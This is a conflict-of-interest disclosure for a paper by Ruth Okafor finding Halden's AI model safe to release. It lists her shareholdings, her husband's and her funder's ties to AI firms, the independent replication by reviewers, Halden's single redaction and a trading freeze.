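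> **Financial interests, 1 December 2026.** Ruth Okafor worked at Halden until March 2025 and owns Halden shares worth $100,000 to $250,000, which is more than half of her savings. She cannot sell them before June 2027. She also owns $15,000 to $50,000 of Micron shares. Her husband is paid partly in shares of his employer, which rents data centres to Halden. This paper finds that Halden's model is safe to release, which would probably benefit all of these holdings. Two reviewers with no investments in AI companies received this statement before they read the paper, repeated its main test and agreed with the result. About 30% of Okafor's salary comes from a foundation that owns shares in AI companies. The foundation did not see the paper before publication. Halden gave her access to the model and could ask her to remove trade secrets, but could not change her conclusions. It asked for one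 deletion, about the number of chips used in training. Neither Okafor nor her husband has traded shares in Halden, its competitors or its suppliers since she began the test in August 2026, and they will not do so until 90 days after publication.
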